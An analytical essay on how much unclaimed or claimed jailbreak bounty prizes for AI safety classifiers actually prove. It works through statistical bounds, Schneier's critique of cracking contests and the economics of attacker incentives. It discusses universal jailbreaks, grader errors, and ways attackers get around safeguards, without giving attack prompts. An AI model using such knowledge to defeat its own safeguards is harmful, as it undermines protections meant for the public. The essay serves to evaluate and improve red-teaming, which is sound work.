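Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thorough the methods of detection were, how many patients took part and for how long. A reader of a bounty report should ask similar questions.

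In the 2024 bounty, Anthropic counted no universal jailbreaks in an estimated 4,720 hours. Dividing the hours by three gives a 95% upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. At 3,242 hours, the low end of Anthropic's estimate, the bound is one per 1,080 hours. If the report that relied on a software fault counted as a universal jailbreak, the bound for 4,720 hours would be about one per 1,000 hours.

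These bounds are not very reassuring, because ten people working 40 hours a week would reach 1,570 hours in about four weeks. The bound also depends on how long people tried. Anthropic considers its production system of January 2026 the most robust of the four it compared, but participants spent only 1,736 hours on it, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak supports a bound of only one per 580 hours.

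### Why the hours are not independent trials

Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 shows how assuming a constant rate can mislead. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so the rule of three would have put the rate at no more than 0.6 finishers a day (3/5). Four entrants then finished in the next two days. Even at 0.6 finishers a day, the chance of four or more finishing in two days would have been only about 3%.

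The rate was not constant, because each winner needed at least 33 hours of work and the chance of a winner rose as people built on what they had learned. Twenty people who try for two hours each therefore test a safeguard much less than one person who tries for 40 hours. Active participants in the 2024 bounty averaged only about 26 hours, so many of the 4,720 hours may have come from people who stopped before they had a realistic chance of winning.

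One way to deal with this is to count people instead of hours. None of the 183 active participants in 2024 succeeded, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of 3/183, or one person in 61. In the February 2025 contest, four of the 339 people who passed at least one question went on to pass all eight, or one in 85. The 2024 result therefore doesn't rule out a success rate as high as the one in 2025, though the two contests defined participants differently.

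What an unclaimed prize shows also depends on who seriously tried to win it. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a survey in which nobody in a city reports a burglary. If 99% of the population answered, burglaries are probably rare or absent, but if only 10% answered, the evidence is much weaker. Anthropic was right to leave the inactive invitees out of its count, since people who never made a serious attempt provide no evidence about the classifiers.

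Even the serious attempts may overlap, because the participants in 2024 had the same description of the system and could read the same public research. Anthropic found that they used a wide range of approaches, which reduces the overlap, but many approaches can still fail for a shared reason that a different kind of attacker would get around. Madry and colleagues' 2017 test, which ran one attack 100,000 times, had a similar limitation.

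The bound also stops applying once someone uses a new method. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to Anthropic's two-stage cascade without finding a fully detailed universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of about one success per 190,000 queries. That bound may have been accurate for those participants, but not for the experts who broke the same system outside the bounty. If one of those experts had published the method, everyone else's success rate could have risen immediately.

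### Comparing the oldest and newest classifiers

When attackers find some breaks, an organiser can compare rates, but chance can strongly affect the comparison when counts are small. Anthropic reported 13 high-risk breaks in 695,000 queries against the oldest of its four classifier designs and one in 198,000 queries against the newest, a 3.7-fold reduction in breaks per query.

The Poisson distribution describes how counts of rare, independent events vary by chance. If an attacker pool should find μ breaks on average, the probability of exactly k breaks is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. An exact 95% interval includes every value of μ that is reasonably compatible with the observed count, leaving out 2.5% at each end. For a single break, the upper end is the value of μ at which one break or none would occur only 2.5% of the time:

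e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, which gives μ ≈ 5.57

Dividing by 198 gives an upper limit of 0.028 breaks per thousand queries for the newest system.

| System | Breaks | Queries | Breaks per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the expected count | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 6.9 to 22.2 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Newest | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

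The intervals overlap across most of the oldest system's range, but two systems can differ even if their intervals overlap somewhat. A more direct test, the conditional binomial test, takes the total of 14 breaks as fixed and calculates how they would be expected to divide between the campaigns if both systems were equally vulnerable. *Statistical methods on detecting differentially expressed genes for RNA-seq data* describes how geneticists use this test to compare gene activity between samples.

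The newest system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries, so each break would have had a 22.2% chance of falling in its campaign. The chance that at most one of the 14 did so is

0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15

If the new system were no harder to break than the old one, a result at least this favourable would still occur about one time in seven. The test is one-sided, meaning it considers only the possibility that the new system is harder to break.

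The result depends heavily on the one person who broke the newest system. Without that break, the test would have given a p-value of 0.778^13, or about 0.04, which most researchers would accept as evidence of an improvement. Given that break, participants would have had to send about 294,000 queries without finding another to reach the usual 5% threshold. Universal jailbreaks provide even less evidence. Attackers found four against the oldest system and none against the newest, but if the systems were equally vulnerable, all four would still have come from the older campaign 37% of the time.

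The evidence is somewhat better for the three newer systems together. They had eight high-risk breaks in 993,000 queries, and the same test against the oldest system gives a p-value of about 0.045. But it's easy to choose a favourable grouping after seeing the counts, a selection effect Mayo warns about. One skilled person may also have found several of the 13 breaks. If so, the breaks were not independent, and chance could explain more of the difference. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between campaigns, so the figures make an improvement likely but don't show how large it was.

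### What a surviving claim covers

An unclaimed prize supports a safety claim only under the conditions the contest tested. Here are the conditions the 2024 bounty tested, each with a case that turned out differently under other conditions.

| Condition | In the 2024 bounty | A case where it seems to have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Contestants broke a later version in February 2025 |
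| Questions | Ten, on weapons of mass destruction | On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
| Access | Queries, a description of the design, and one retry per report for most of the programme | Government testers who could see the classifiers' scores found universal jailbreaks in other versions |
| Rule for a break | One jailbreak that gets half the unguarded model's detail on every question | Two winners in February 2025 answered every question, but with separate jailbreaks |
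| Period | About two months | Nobody finished the 2025 demonstration in five days, and four entrants finished in the next two |

An accurate statement of the 2024 result would list all of these conditions, give the number of people who made a serious attempt, and mention the report that Anthropic excluded. That would be clumsy, so companies understandably shorten it to "no universal jailbreak was found". Readers then tend to apply the short version to the product they are using.

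Anthropic also cautioned that it had tested only a chatbot with a fixed list of questions, so the result does not show how classifiers would perform in other settings. A developer can argue that a new version will resist attacks because it uses the same method as the version people tested. That may be a good argument, but it depends on how similar the two versions are, and the unclaimed prize is not evidence of that.

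### Schneier's case against cracking contests

In December 1998, when companies were offering prizes to anyone who could break their encryption products, Schneier argued that contests were a terrible way to demonstrate security. Most of his objections still apply to AI, although developers can now answer some of them better.

Schneier objected that contests are unfair because sponsors often hid the algorithm and accepted only one kind of success. Cryptanalysts normally assume an attacker knows everything except the secret key, and they count any result that weakens the system, even a theoretical one. Schneier listed six encryption systems and components that people broke within months of learning how they worked, though some had been in wide use for years.

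Anthropic told its 2024 participants how the system was designed but did not give them the weights. It can defend this by pointing out that an ordinary attacker doesn't have a hosted chatbot's weights either, because they stay on the company's servers, whereas every buyer of an encryption product has a copy of the algorithm. I think this is a good defense for a hosted model, as long as nobody steals the weights. It doesn't work for models that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss-20b.

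Anthropic has also partly answered the complaint about narrow definitions by counting, in its later campaigns, attacks that answered at least six of the eight questions. Schneier himself went further when he and his colleagues offered $10,000 for the best critical analysis of Twofish, a cipher they had designed, without defining in advance what a winning analysis was. OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge in 2025 was similar. Such contests may turn up more weaknesses, but they can't test a claim that nobody will succeed.

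Schneier also objected that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each work for 100 hours, they may all have tried the same things, and some may have no relevant skill, so the 1,000-hour total means little. AI companies can answer this objection better than the contest sponsors of 1998 could, because every attack on a hosted model goes through the company's servers. Anthropic used its logs to estimate hours and identify active participants. It could also publish how many distinct approaches people tried, and whether new ones were still appearing when the contest closed, without describing any of them. But the logs wouldn't include work that people did on other models, and readers couldn't tell from a count of approaches whether anyone competent had tried them.

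Schneier's third complaint was that prizes are rarely good incentives. At a conservative $125 an hour for a competent cryptanalyst, $10,000 would pay for two weeks of work, which he thought was not enough even to read through the code. He thought prizes would start to be interesting at about $1 million. The analyst might also find nothing, lose to someone faster or face a sponsor who refused to pay, and could instead take paid work or publish a paper. At Schneier's 1998 rate, Anthropic's top prize of $15,000 would pay for three weeks of work, and the later $35,000 would pay for seven.

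Schneier made an exception for the RSA challenges, which he thought succeeded because researchers already wanted to factor large numbers and the contest only drew attention to their work. Jailbreaking may be similar, since people attacked the February 2025 demonstration for two days before Anthropic offered a prize. But participants in private bounties usually can't publish their findings, which removes one of the rewards that Schneier expected to attract good analysts.

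*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, added that a successful attacker may not report the break. Someone who finds a weakness during a contest could gain far more by waiting until the product ships. An AI company can partly protect itself by searching its logs for unreported attacks, but the logs won't show a method that the attacker developed on another model and never tried in the contest. Frequent updates also make waiting riskier for the attacker, because a method that works today may fail after the next update. Anthropic's standing bounty covers classifiers already in service, though, so a dishonest participant would not have to wait for a release.

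Schneier regarded contests as little more than publicity. Another reply in the same discussion pointed out that a sponsor has a great interest in measuring the state of the art. AI companies clearly share this interest, and Anthropic has used attacks from its contests to improve its classifiers. A contest can therefore be worth running even if outsiders should conclude very little from the result.

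Schneier illustrated his case by imagining a $10,000 prize for the first person to break into his home and steal a book. If nobody takes the book, burglars may not have heard about the prize. A burglar might also have got in and decided to return when there was something more valuable to take, or forged the deed to the house instead of breaking in. Attackers may likewise be able to avoid an AI safeguard without defeating it, as during the 11 months when Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons classifiers on contractor traffic.

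He concluded that a system's trustworthiness should be judged by how much people have analyzed it. People trusted the ciphers DES and RSA because experts had studied them for years or decades. AI systems are harder to study for that long because developers keep replacing them, and larger prizes or fairer rules would not change that. RSA-2048 has been the same number since 2001, so every year of failed attempts adds to the evidence that it is hard to factor. Anthropic's four campaigns tested four classifier designs, so the hours people spent attacking one design are evidence about the next only to the extent that the two share the same weaknesses.

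### When a claimed prize misleads

A win can also be misleading, most obviously if the grader was wrong. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers and makes each error independently. Someone who submits 40 such answers to one question has a 33% chance of passing it. Successful participants needed at least that many rounds of grading on the sixth question of the 2025 demonstration. The chance of passing all eight questions this way is about one in 7,000, so random errors probably don't explain the four successes. Systematic errors are a greater danger, because the same kind of wrongly accepted answer may work on every question. That happened on a smaller scale in 2024.

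A win may also come from luck or a bug. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, and some winning attacks in the Gray Swan arenas failed when the organisers repeated them. In February 2025 an interface bug let some participants advance without jailbreaking the model. Organisers can reduce these errors by running each winning attack several times and having an expert read the answers before announcing a winner.

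Even a real break may matter less than the announcement suggests. It may be too narrow to be strong evidence against a claim about universal jailbreaks, or it may reveal something the attacker could have found elsewhere, as Anthropic argued about the Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026.

People can also read too much into the difference between a contest with a winner and one without. Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours of testing in 2024, and one in about 3,700 hours in February 2025. Even at the 2025 rate, there would have been a 28% chance of finding none in 2024.

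A safeguard that somebody breaks may even be better than one that nobody breaks. If attackers find one break in 3,700 hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate of breaks is about one per 780 hours. If a prize goes unclaimed after only 300 hours, the bound is higher, at about one per 100 hours.

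## How prize size and the attacker pool limit the conclusion

How hard people attack a system depends partly on how much the organiser pays and whom it admits, and the main cases differ widely in both.

| Case | Prize | Entrants | Access | Effort | Outcome | What the organiser published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA numbers, 2001 list | $10,000 to $200,000 each | Anyone | The number itself | Not recorded | Two factored before the list closed in 2007 | The numbers and prizes |
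| Digit classifier, 2017 to 2022 | None | Any researcher | Weights secret until October 2017, then public | Not recorded | Accuracy down to 92.76% without the weights, 88.00% with them | Code, network, leaderboard |
| Anthropic's bounty, 2024 | Up to $15,000 a report; $95,000 in all | 405 people, by invitation | Guarded model and a description of its design | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak counted, one excluded | Scores, estimated hours, exclusions |
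| Anthropic's demonstration, February 2025 | $10,000 and $20,000; $55,000 in all | Anyone | Guarded model, immediate verdicts | 3,700 hours by people who passed a question, over 10,000 by everyone | Four entries passed every level, one with a clearly universal jailbreak | Hours, winners, average scores |
| Anthropic's four campaigns, 2025 | Top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000 | Vetted participants | Guarded model | About 1.7 million queries | 21 high-risk breaks, five of them universal | Breaks, queries, some hours |
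| Gray Swan's agent contest, 2025 | $171,800 in all | Almost 2,000 people | Chat with disguised models | 1.8 million attempts | Every model broken in every scenario | Success rates, 15 of 22 model names |
| Gray Swan's hidden-instruction contest | $40,000 in all | 464 people | One text that the agent reads | 271,588 attempts | Every model broken at least once | Success rates, 95 attacks |
| OpenAI's biology bounties, 2025 and 2026 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Vetted applicants | The model or product, under an NDA | Not published | Not published | The terms |

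### When an attack is worth the attacker's time

Suppose an attacker cares only about money. Let V be the prize, p the chance of winning it, h the hours the attack will take, and w what the attacker could earn in an hour elsewhere. The attack is worth trying only if

p × V > h × w, or p > hw / V

If an attacker's time is worth $100 an hour, less than the $125 that Schneier called conservative for a cryptanalyst in 1998, a 100-hour attack costs $10,000. A $35,000 prize justifies that cost only if the chance of winning is above 29%. Three months of full-time work, or 480 hours, costs $48,000. A $35,000 prize doesn't cover that even if the attacker is certain to win, and a $50,000 prize justifies it only if the chance of winning is above 96%.

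| Hours of work | Cost at $100 an hour | Chance needed for $15,000 | For $35,000 | For $50,000 | For $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (average winner, February 2025) | $5,000 | 33% | 14% | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | $10,000 | 67% | 29% | 20% | 4% |
| 480 | $48,000 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 96% | 19% |

The last column is there because some software bounties pay that much. In 2025, Google gave $250,000 rewards to people who demonstrated a complete attack that escaped the Chrome browser's protective "sandbox", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. Few people earn close to that. More than 700 researchers shared the $17.1 million, an average of about $24,000 each. But someone with both sets of skills and three free months could earn more from software bounties than from a jailbreak bounty.

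Attackers can also stop early. If each hour of work has the same chance λ of winning a prize V, that hour is worth λV, and the attacker should continue only while λV exceeds w, the value of an hour of their time. The 2024 bounty is compatible with a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. At that rate, an hour spent on the $15,000 top prize was worth about $10, leaving aside the awards for partial success. For Anthropic's production system of January 2026, the figure is about $60. An unclaimed prize becomes less attractive as people conclude that it is hard to win, so a developer that persuades attackers its safeguard is strong will need a larger prize to get them to test it.

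### What the attackers earned

Anthropic is the only organiser in the first table that has published estimates of hours. In 2024 it paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour. Based on the confidence interval for the hours, average hourly pay was between $13 and $29. For the demonstration, it paid $55,000 for 3,700 hours, or about $15 an hour, and at most $5.50 counting the hours of people who never passed a question. At $100 an hour, the 3,700 hours would have cost $370,000.

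These averages hide very unequal pay. The demonstration paid all its prize money to four winning entries, one of them from a team of two, at roughly $275 an hour. In each of the two Gray Swan contests, the prizes came to about $86 per entrant.

Low average pay doesn't prove that the attackers were weak, because a skilled attacker can expect to earn more than average. It does suggest that many of them either had other motives or valued their time at much less than $100 an hour. People attacked the February 2025 demonstration for two days before there was any prize. $100 an hour is also a high wage in much of the world, and Google's bounties paid researchers in 68 countries in 2023. For someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, three months' work costs $9,600, which a $35,000 prize would cover on average if the chance of winning were about 27%.

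An unclaimed prize is weak evidence about attacks that cost more to find than the prize is worth. Suppose a system's only universal jailbreak takes an expert 480 hours to find. At $100 an hour, that work is worth $48,000, so nobody working at that rate will look for it for a $35,000 prize. The prize will probably go unclaimed whether or not the jailbreak exists, which means q in the Bayesian formula is close to zero. An enthusiast might still find it, but enthusiasts seldom work on a challenge for three months, and the active participants in 2024 averaged about 26 hours.

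OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 found some, using the equivalent of over 700,000 processor hours. At an assumed $1 an hour, the search would cost over $700,000, more than 14 times the $50,000 top reward in OpenAI's bounty, so no outsider would have had a financial reason to run it for the prize.

### The cost to break

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed that a standing reward could measure security in dollars. He defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers already estimated something similar from the price of computers and the best known methods. Schechter wanted a market to estimate this cost for ordinary software, where nobody can calculate it.

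His argument reverses the entry condition. The expected cost of a break is hw/p, because someone with a one-in-four chance per attempt will need four attempts on average. Anyone whose cost was below V could expect to profit by claiming the prize. So if the developer pays for every flaw, repairs each one, and the reports then stop, the cost to break must be at least V. This holds even if nobody tries, as long as capable people knew about the offer and correctly judged that it wasn't worth their time.

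Buying a single break sets an upper limit on the cost to break a system. If someone sold a flaw to the developer for a given price, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break was no higher. Anthropic paid $20,000 for a universal jailbreak in February 2025, so breaking the version in the demonstration cost at most that much. The true cost may have been much lower, since 50 hours of a winner's time at $100 an hour is $5,000, although that leaves out the time of everyone who tried and failed.

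Schechter cited RSA's $200,000 prize as an early example of a reassuring lower bound. It suited his purpose well because anybody could enter, the target never changed, and nobody could dispute a correct answer. AI bounties meet these conditions less well.

The developer must pay for every unique flaw. OpenAI's first-winner rule does not meet this condition, but Anthropic's standing programme comes closer.

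People must also be able to sell a flaw anonymously. Schechter reasoned that if a finder sold a flaw cheaply to several criminals, one of them could profit by reselling it to the developer. A vetted bounty discourages this resale. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and someone who had just bought a jailbreak from a criminal would be unlikely to apply.

Most importantly, attackers must have a good idea of their chance of success, p. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) pointed out that people who look for flaws spend time whether or not they find one, and that they must first learn how the product works. He therefore treated an unclaimed reward as only an approximation of the cost to break, since the price people demand also covers risk and the trouble of taking part. Software testers can at least draw on decades of experience with similar programs, but few people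 in 2024 had ever attacked a model guarded by classifiers, so attackers' guesses about p could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten.

Ozment suggested several ways to make the reward a better measure. The developer could start with a high reward, so that learning the product would be worth people's time, and commit to a minimum period or a minimum total payout. A trusted third party could hold the money and judge the reports, so that the developer couldn't wrongly reject a report as a duplicate. HackerOne manages Anthropic's programme, but Anthropic keeps the final say over what counts.

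Schechter also proposed raising the reward gradually until someone claims it. A tester who can find a flaw for $10,000 would prefer a higher reward but can't wait long, because someone with slightly higher costs may claim it first. The reward at which the first report arrives is therefore a fair estimate of the cost to break the system. OpenAI's increase from $25,000 to $50,000 looks like one step of such a scheme. If OpenAI published the date and reward of each successful report, outsiders could estimate that cost.

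How much a given cost to break can protect depends on whether the attack can be reused. In Schechter's example, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to guard $100 from a thief, unless the thief can reuse the attack on ten or more victims. A universal jailbreak is reusable almost by definition. Ozment conceded that a widely used product guards far more than any reward its maker would offer, and thought the measure was mainly useful for comparing products. But that only works if the products face comparable tests. OpenAI's $50,000 and Anthropic's $35,000 don't show that OpenAI's models are harder to break, because the companies use different questions, rules and attackers.

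### Whether larger rewards bring more finds

If attackers respond to money, a larger unclaimed prize should be better evidence than a smaller one. The best data on this come from software bounties, where the older studies are less clear than the newer one.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. A programme with twice as many researchers typically had about 2.1 times as many valid finds, and each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. Programmes with many flaws may attract more people, which could partly explain the higher number of finds. But the results also fit the idea that each person has a particular set of skills, finds the flaws those skills can uncover in one target, and moves on.

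Programmes that paid more also received more reports, but this link disappeared when Maillart and colleagues gave each programme its own baseline in their model. This is weak evidence that money has no effect, because they treated each programme's average bounty as constant over time, so the model had almost no variation from which to estimate one.

Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it raised its posted rewards for the most serious flaws by up to 200%, after more than ten years with little change. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared 957 flaws that 487 researchers had reported to the affected programmes in 2023 and 2024 with reports to two Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same. The number of high-value flaws rose after the increase, partly because experienced participants turned to more serious targets and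 partly because skilled newcomers joined. Help Net Security's *How to get better results from bug bounty programs without wasting money* (2025) adds that well-documented reports also increased.

Several of the researchers work for Google, and the data cover only six months after the change. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, which may account for some of the rise. The direction of the result is still convincing because Wang and colleagues left out finds from special events and grants for top researchers, which probably made the increase look smaller.

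Their result doesn't show that higher pay creates more skilled attackers overall. Among the large programmes, only Google raised its rewards in that period, so it may have drawn people away from others. Maillart and colleagues had found a similar effect on HackerOne, where each new programme reduced reports to every existing one by about one a month. OpenAI and Anthropic may likewise be competing for the same few people.

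Attention to a bounty also fades. In the HackerOne data, weekly finds fell roughly in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch, so a year-old programme receives about a fifth as many finds per week as it did in its first week. The decline comes partly from easy flaws running out and partly from people leaving, and an organiser who sees only the reports can't separate the two. A lack of reports in the twelfth month of a standing AI bounty may therefore mean that hardly anyone is still trying. Maillart and colleagues recommend drawing attention to major changes, when new flaws are most likely, and perhaps raising rewards for a time. A company that releases a new model every few months could do this with each release.

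A developer that trusts its safeguard could afford a much larger prize than any offered so far. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will win $500,000, its expected payout is $25,000, far less than Anthropic paid out in 2024. With that prize, a 480-hour attack would be worth trying for anyone with more than about a 10% chance of winning. But if the developer is wrong and pays for every find, the total could be very large, which Ozment counted among the basic weaknesses of the scheme. He also warned that an employee could plant a subtle flaw and share the reward with an outside tester.

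### Who stays out of the pool

Anthropic rejected about half of the 800 applicants in 2024, and fewer than half of the people it invited became active. If each person finds only what their own skills allow, a company gains more from unfamiliar attackers than from proven ones, even though experienced people are probably better attackers on average. Maillart and colleagues advise recruiting newcomers for this reason. Companies have good reasons to choose who attacks an unreleased system, but Maillart and colleagues note that selecting participants is costly and shrinks the pool. In May 2025, Anthropic instead began by inviting people from its 2024 bounty.

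The payment rule also affects who enters. Suppose ten equally good attackers could each find a universal jailbreak given enough time. If only the first to find one wins $35,000, each has a 10% chance of winning, so the prize has an expected value of $3,500, enough to pay for 35 hours of work at $100 an hour. If every different jailbreak wins, each attacker can expect up to the full $35,000. Under an NDA, attackers can't see which jailbreaks others have already reported, so they have to guess how likely their own is to be new.

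Some people would accept less money if they received public credit. Ozment noted that security researchers often reported flaws for no pay, apparently for the reputation, and he proposed crediting the finder, by name or pseudonym, when the developer released a fix. Private bounties remove most of this incentive, which is likely to discourage academics, who need publications, and well-known jailbreakers.

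Legal risk may keep others out. Entrants to Anthropic's programme have permission to attack only the copy of the model it gives them, and only for authorised testing. Anyone who attacks the ordinary product without joining has no such permission, and may lose their account or fear a legal claim. Ozment wanted testers to be able to stay anonymous, partly to protect them from retaliation by the developer. AI companies have to know who their testers are, so a cautious outsider depends on the company's goodwill.

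Some attackers would rather keep a jailbreak or sell it than report it. In Ozment's analysis, the developer never hears of a flaw if the finder values using it more than the reward, or if a criminal will pay more. He thought a rational seller would usually prefer the legal reward to an illegal sale at the same price, so a bounty at least raises the price that criminals must offer. But a finder can also report a flaw and then sell it before the developer fixes it. Ozment proposed withholding part of the reward if attacks appeared in that period. This risk may be smaller for classifiers than for software that customers have to update themselves, because Anthropic can train a new classifier in under an hour and deploy it within days.

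None of these groups appears in the count of hours, and neither do the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage cascade outside the bounty.

### AI systems as cheap attackers

The entry condition assumes that an attack takes human time, which is becoming less true. In 2026, according to SecurityWeek, widely available AI tools led to a surge of vulnerability reports that overwhelmed some organisations. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped accepting new reports for a time. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google raised rewards for Android, cut some for Chrome, and began asking for short reports with concrete proof that a flaw exists. Google still expected to pay out more in 2026 than its record total for 2025. When flaws take less work to find, one would expect more finds at a lower price each.

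Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent could carry out the 480-hour attack for $2,000 of computing. A 6% chance of winning a $35,000 prize would then justify the attempt, whereas without the agent even a certain win would not. An unclaimed prize would be evidence about much harder attacks than before. The same agent could also attack every new version of a safeguard for a thousand hours, which no group of volunteers will do.

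The same fall in price also helps malicious attackers. The cost to break an unchanged system can drop as attackers' tools improve, so a prize that went unclaimed in 2024 is weak evidence about what people can do to the same classifiers in 2026. The RSA numbers had this problem too, but in that case everyone could see the cost of factoring fall.

AI attackers may also be less varied than human ones. A thousand copies of one model are likely to try similar things, and if people find new flaws because they each think differently, extra copies add little. The human crowd that Nasr and colleagues recruited beat their search program largely because it was large and varied. Honest testers may also lack the best tools. To prevent abuse, Anthropic and OpenAI made Claude Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber available only to limited groups, and a commercial model may refuse to help attack another one.

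A jailbreak bounty that received thousands of machine-written reports would have to rely more on an automated grader to check them. The automated grader was the weakest part of Anthropic's 2024 test. The bounty might also have to close for a while, as the Internet Bug Bounty did, and while closed it would have no winners, even if the system were weak.

### Whether the pool only has to match the real attackers

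A developer can reply that it doesn't matter that $15,000 was too little to interest the world's best attackers, because Anthropic's protections are meant to stop people with a basic scientific education, not teams of specialists. If 183 experienced jailbreakers failed, an undergraduate would probably fail too.

The reply works for an undergraduate who attacks alone and gives up after a weekend. But bounty participants don't match real attackers' persistence, even if they are better at jailbreaking. A bounty hunter considers what else they could do to earn money, whereas someone who wants to build a weapon considers whether the weapon is worth the effort. Anthropic expects building one to take weeks or months, and a person willing to spend that long in a laboratory may well spend 480 hours on the safeguard first. If they value success at $1 million and their time at $100 an hour, the attack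 is worth trying even with a 5% chance of success.

Real attackers can use jailbreaks that others have published or sold, so the relevant skill level is that of the best attacker willing to share or sell them. A bounty that selects applicants for their ethics will not recruit that person. AI tools further narrow the gap between unskilled and skilled attackers, since an unskilled attacker with a capable agent may soon do what only a specialist could do at the time of the bounty.

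For the reply to succeed, the developer would have to match its testers to real attackers in time as well as skill. It could hire ten people with the right background to work full-time for three months, and offer a large bonus for a universal jailbreak to motivate them. That would be 4,800 hours, almost the same total as in the 2024 bounty, but each person would spend 480 hours on the system instead of 26. At $100 an hour, their time would cost $480,000, about five times what Anthropic paid.
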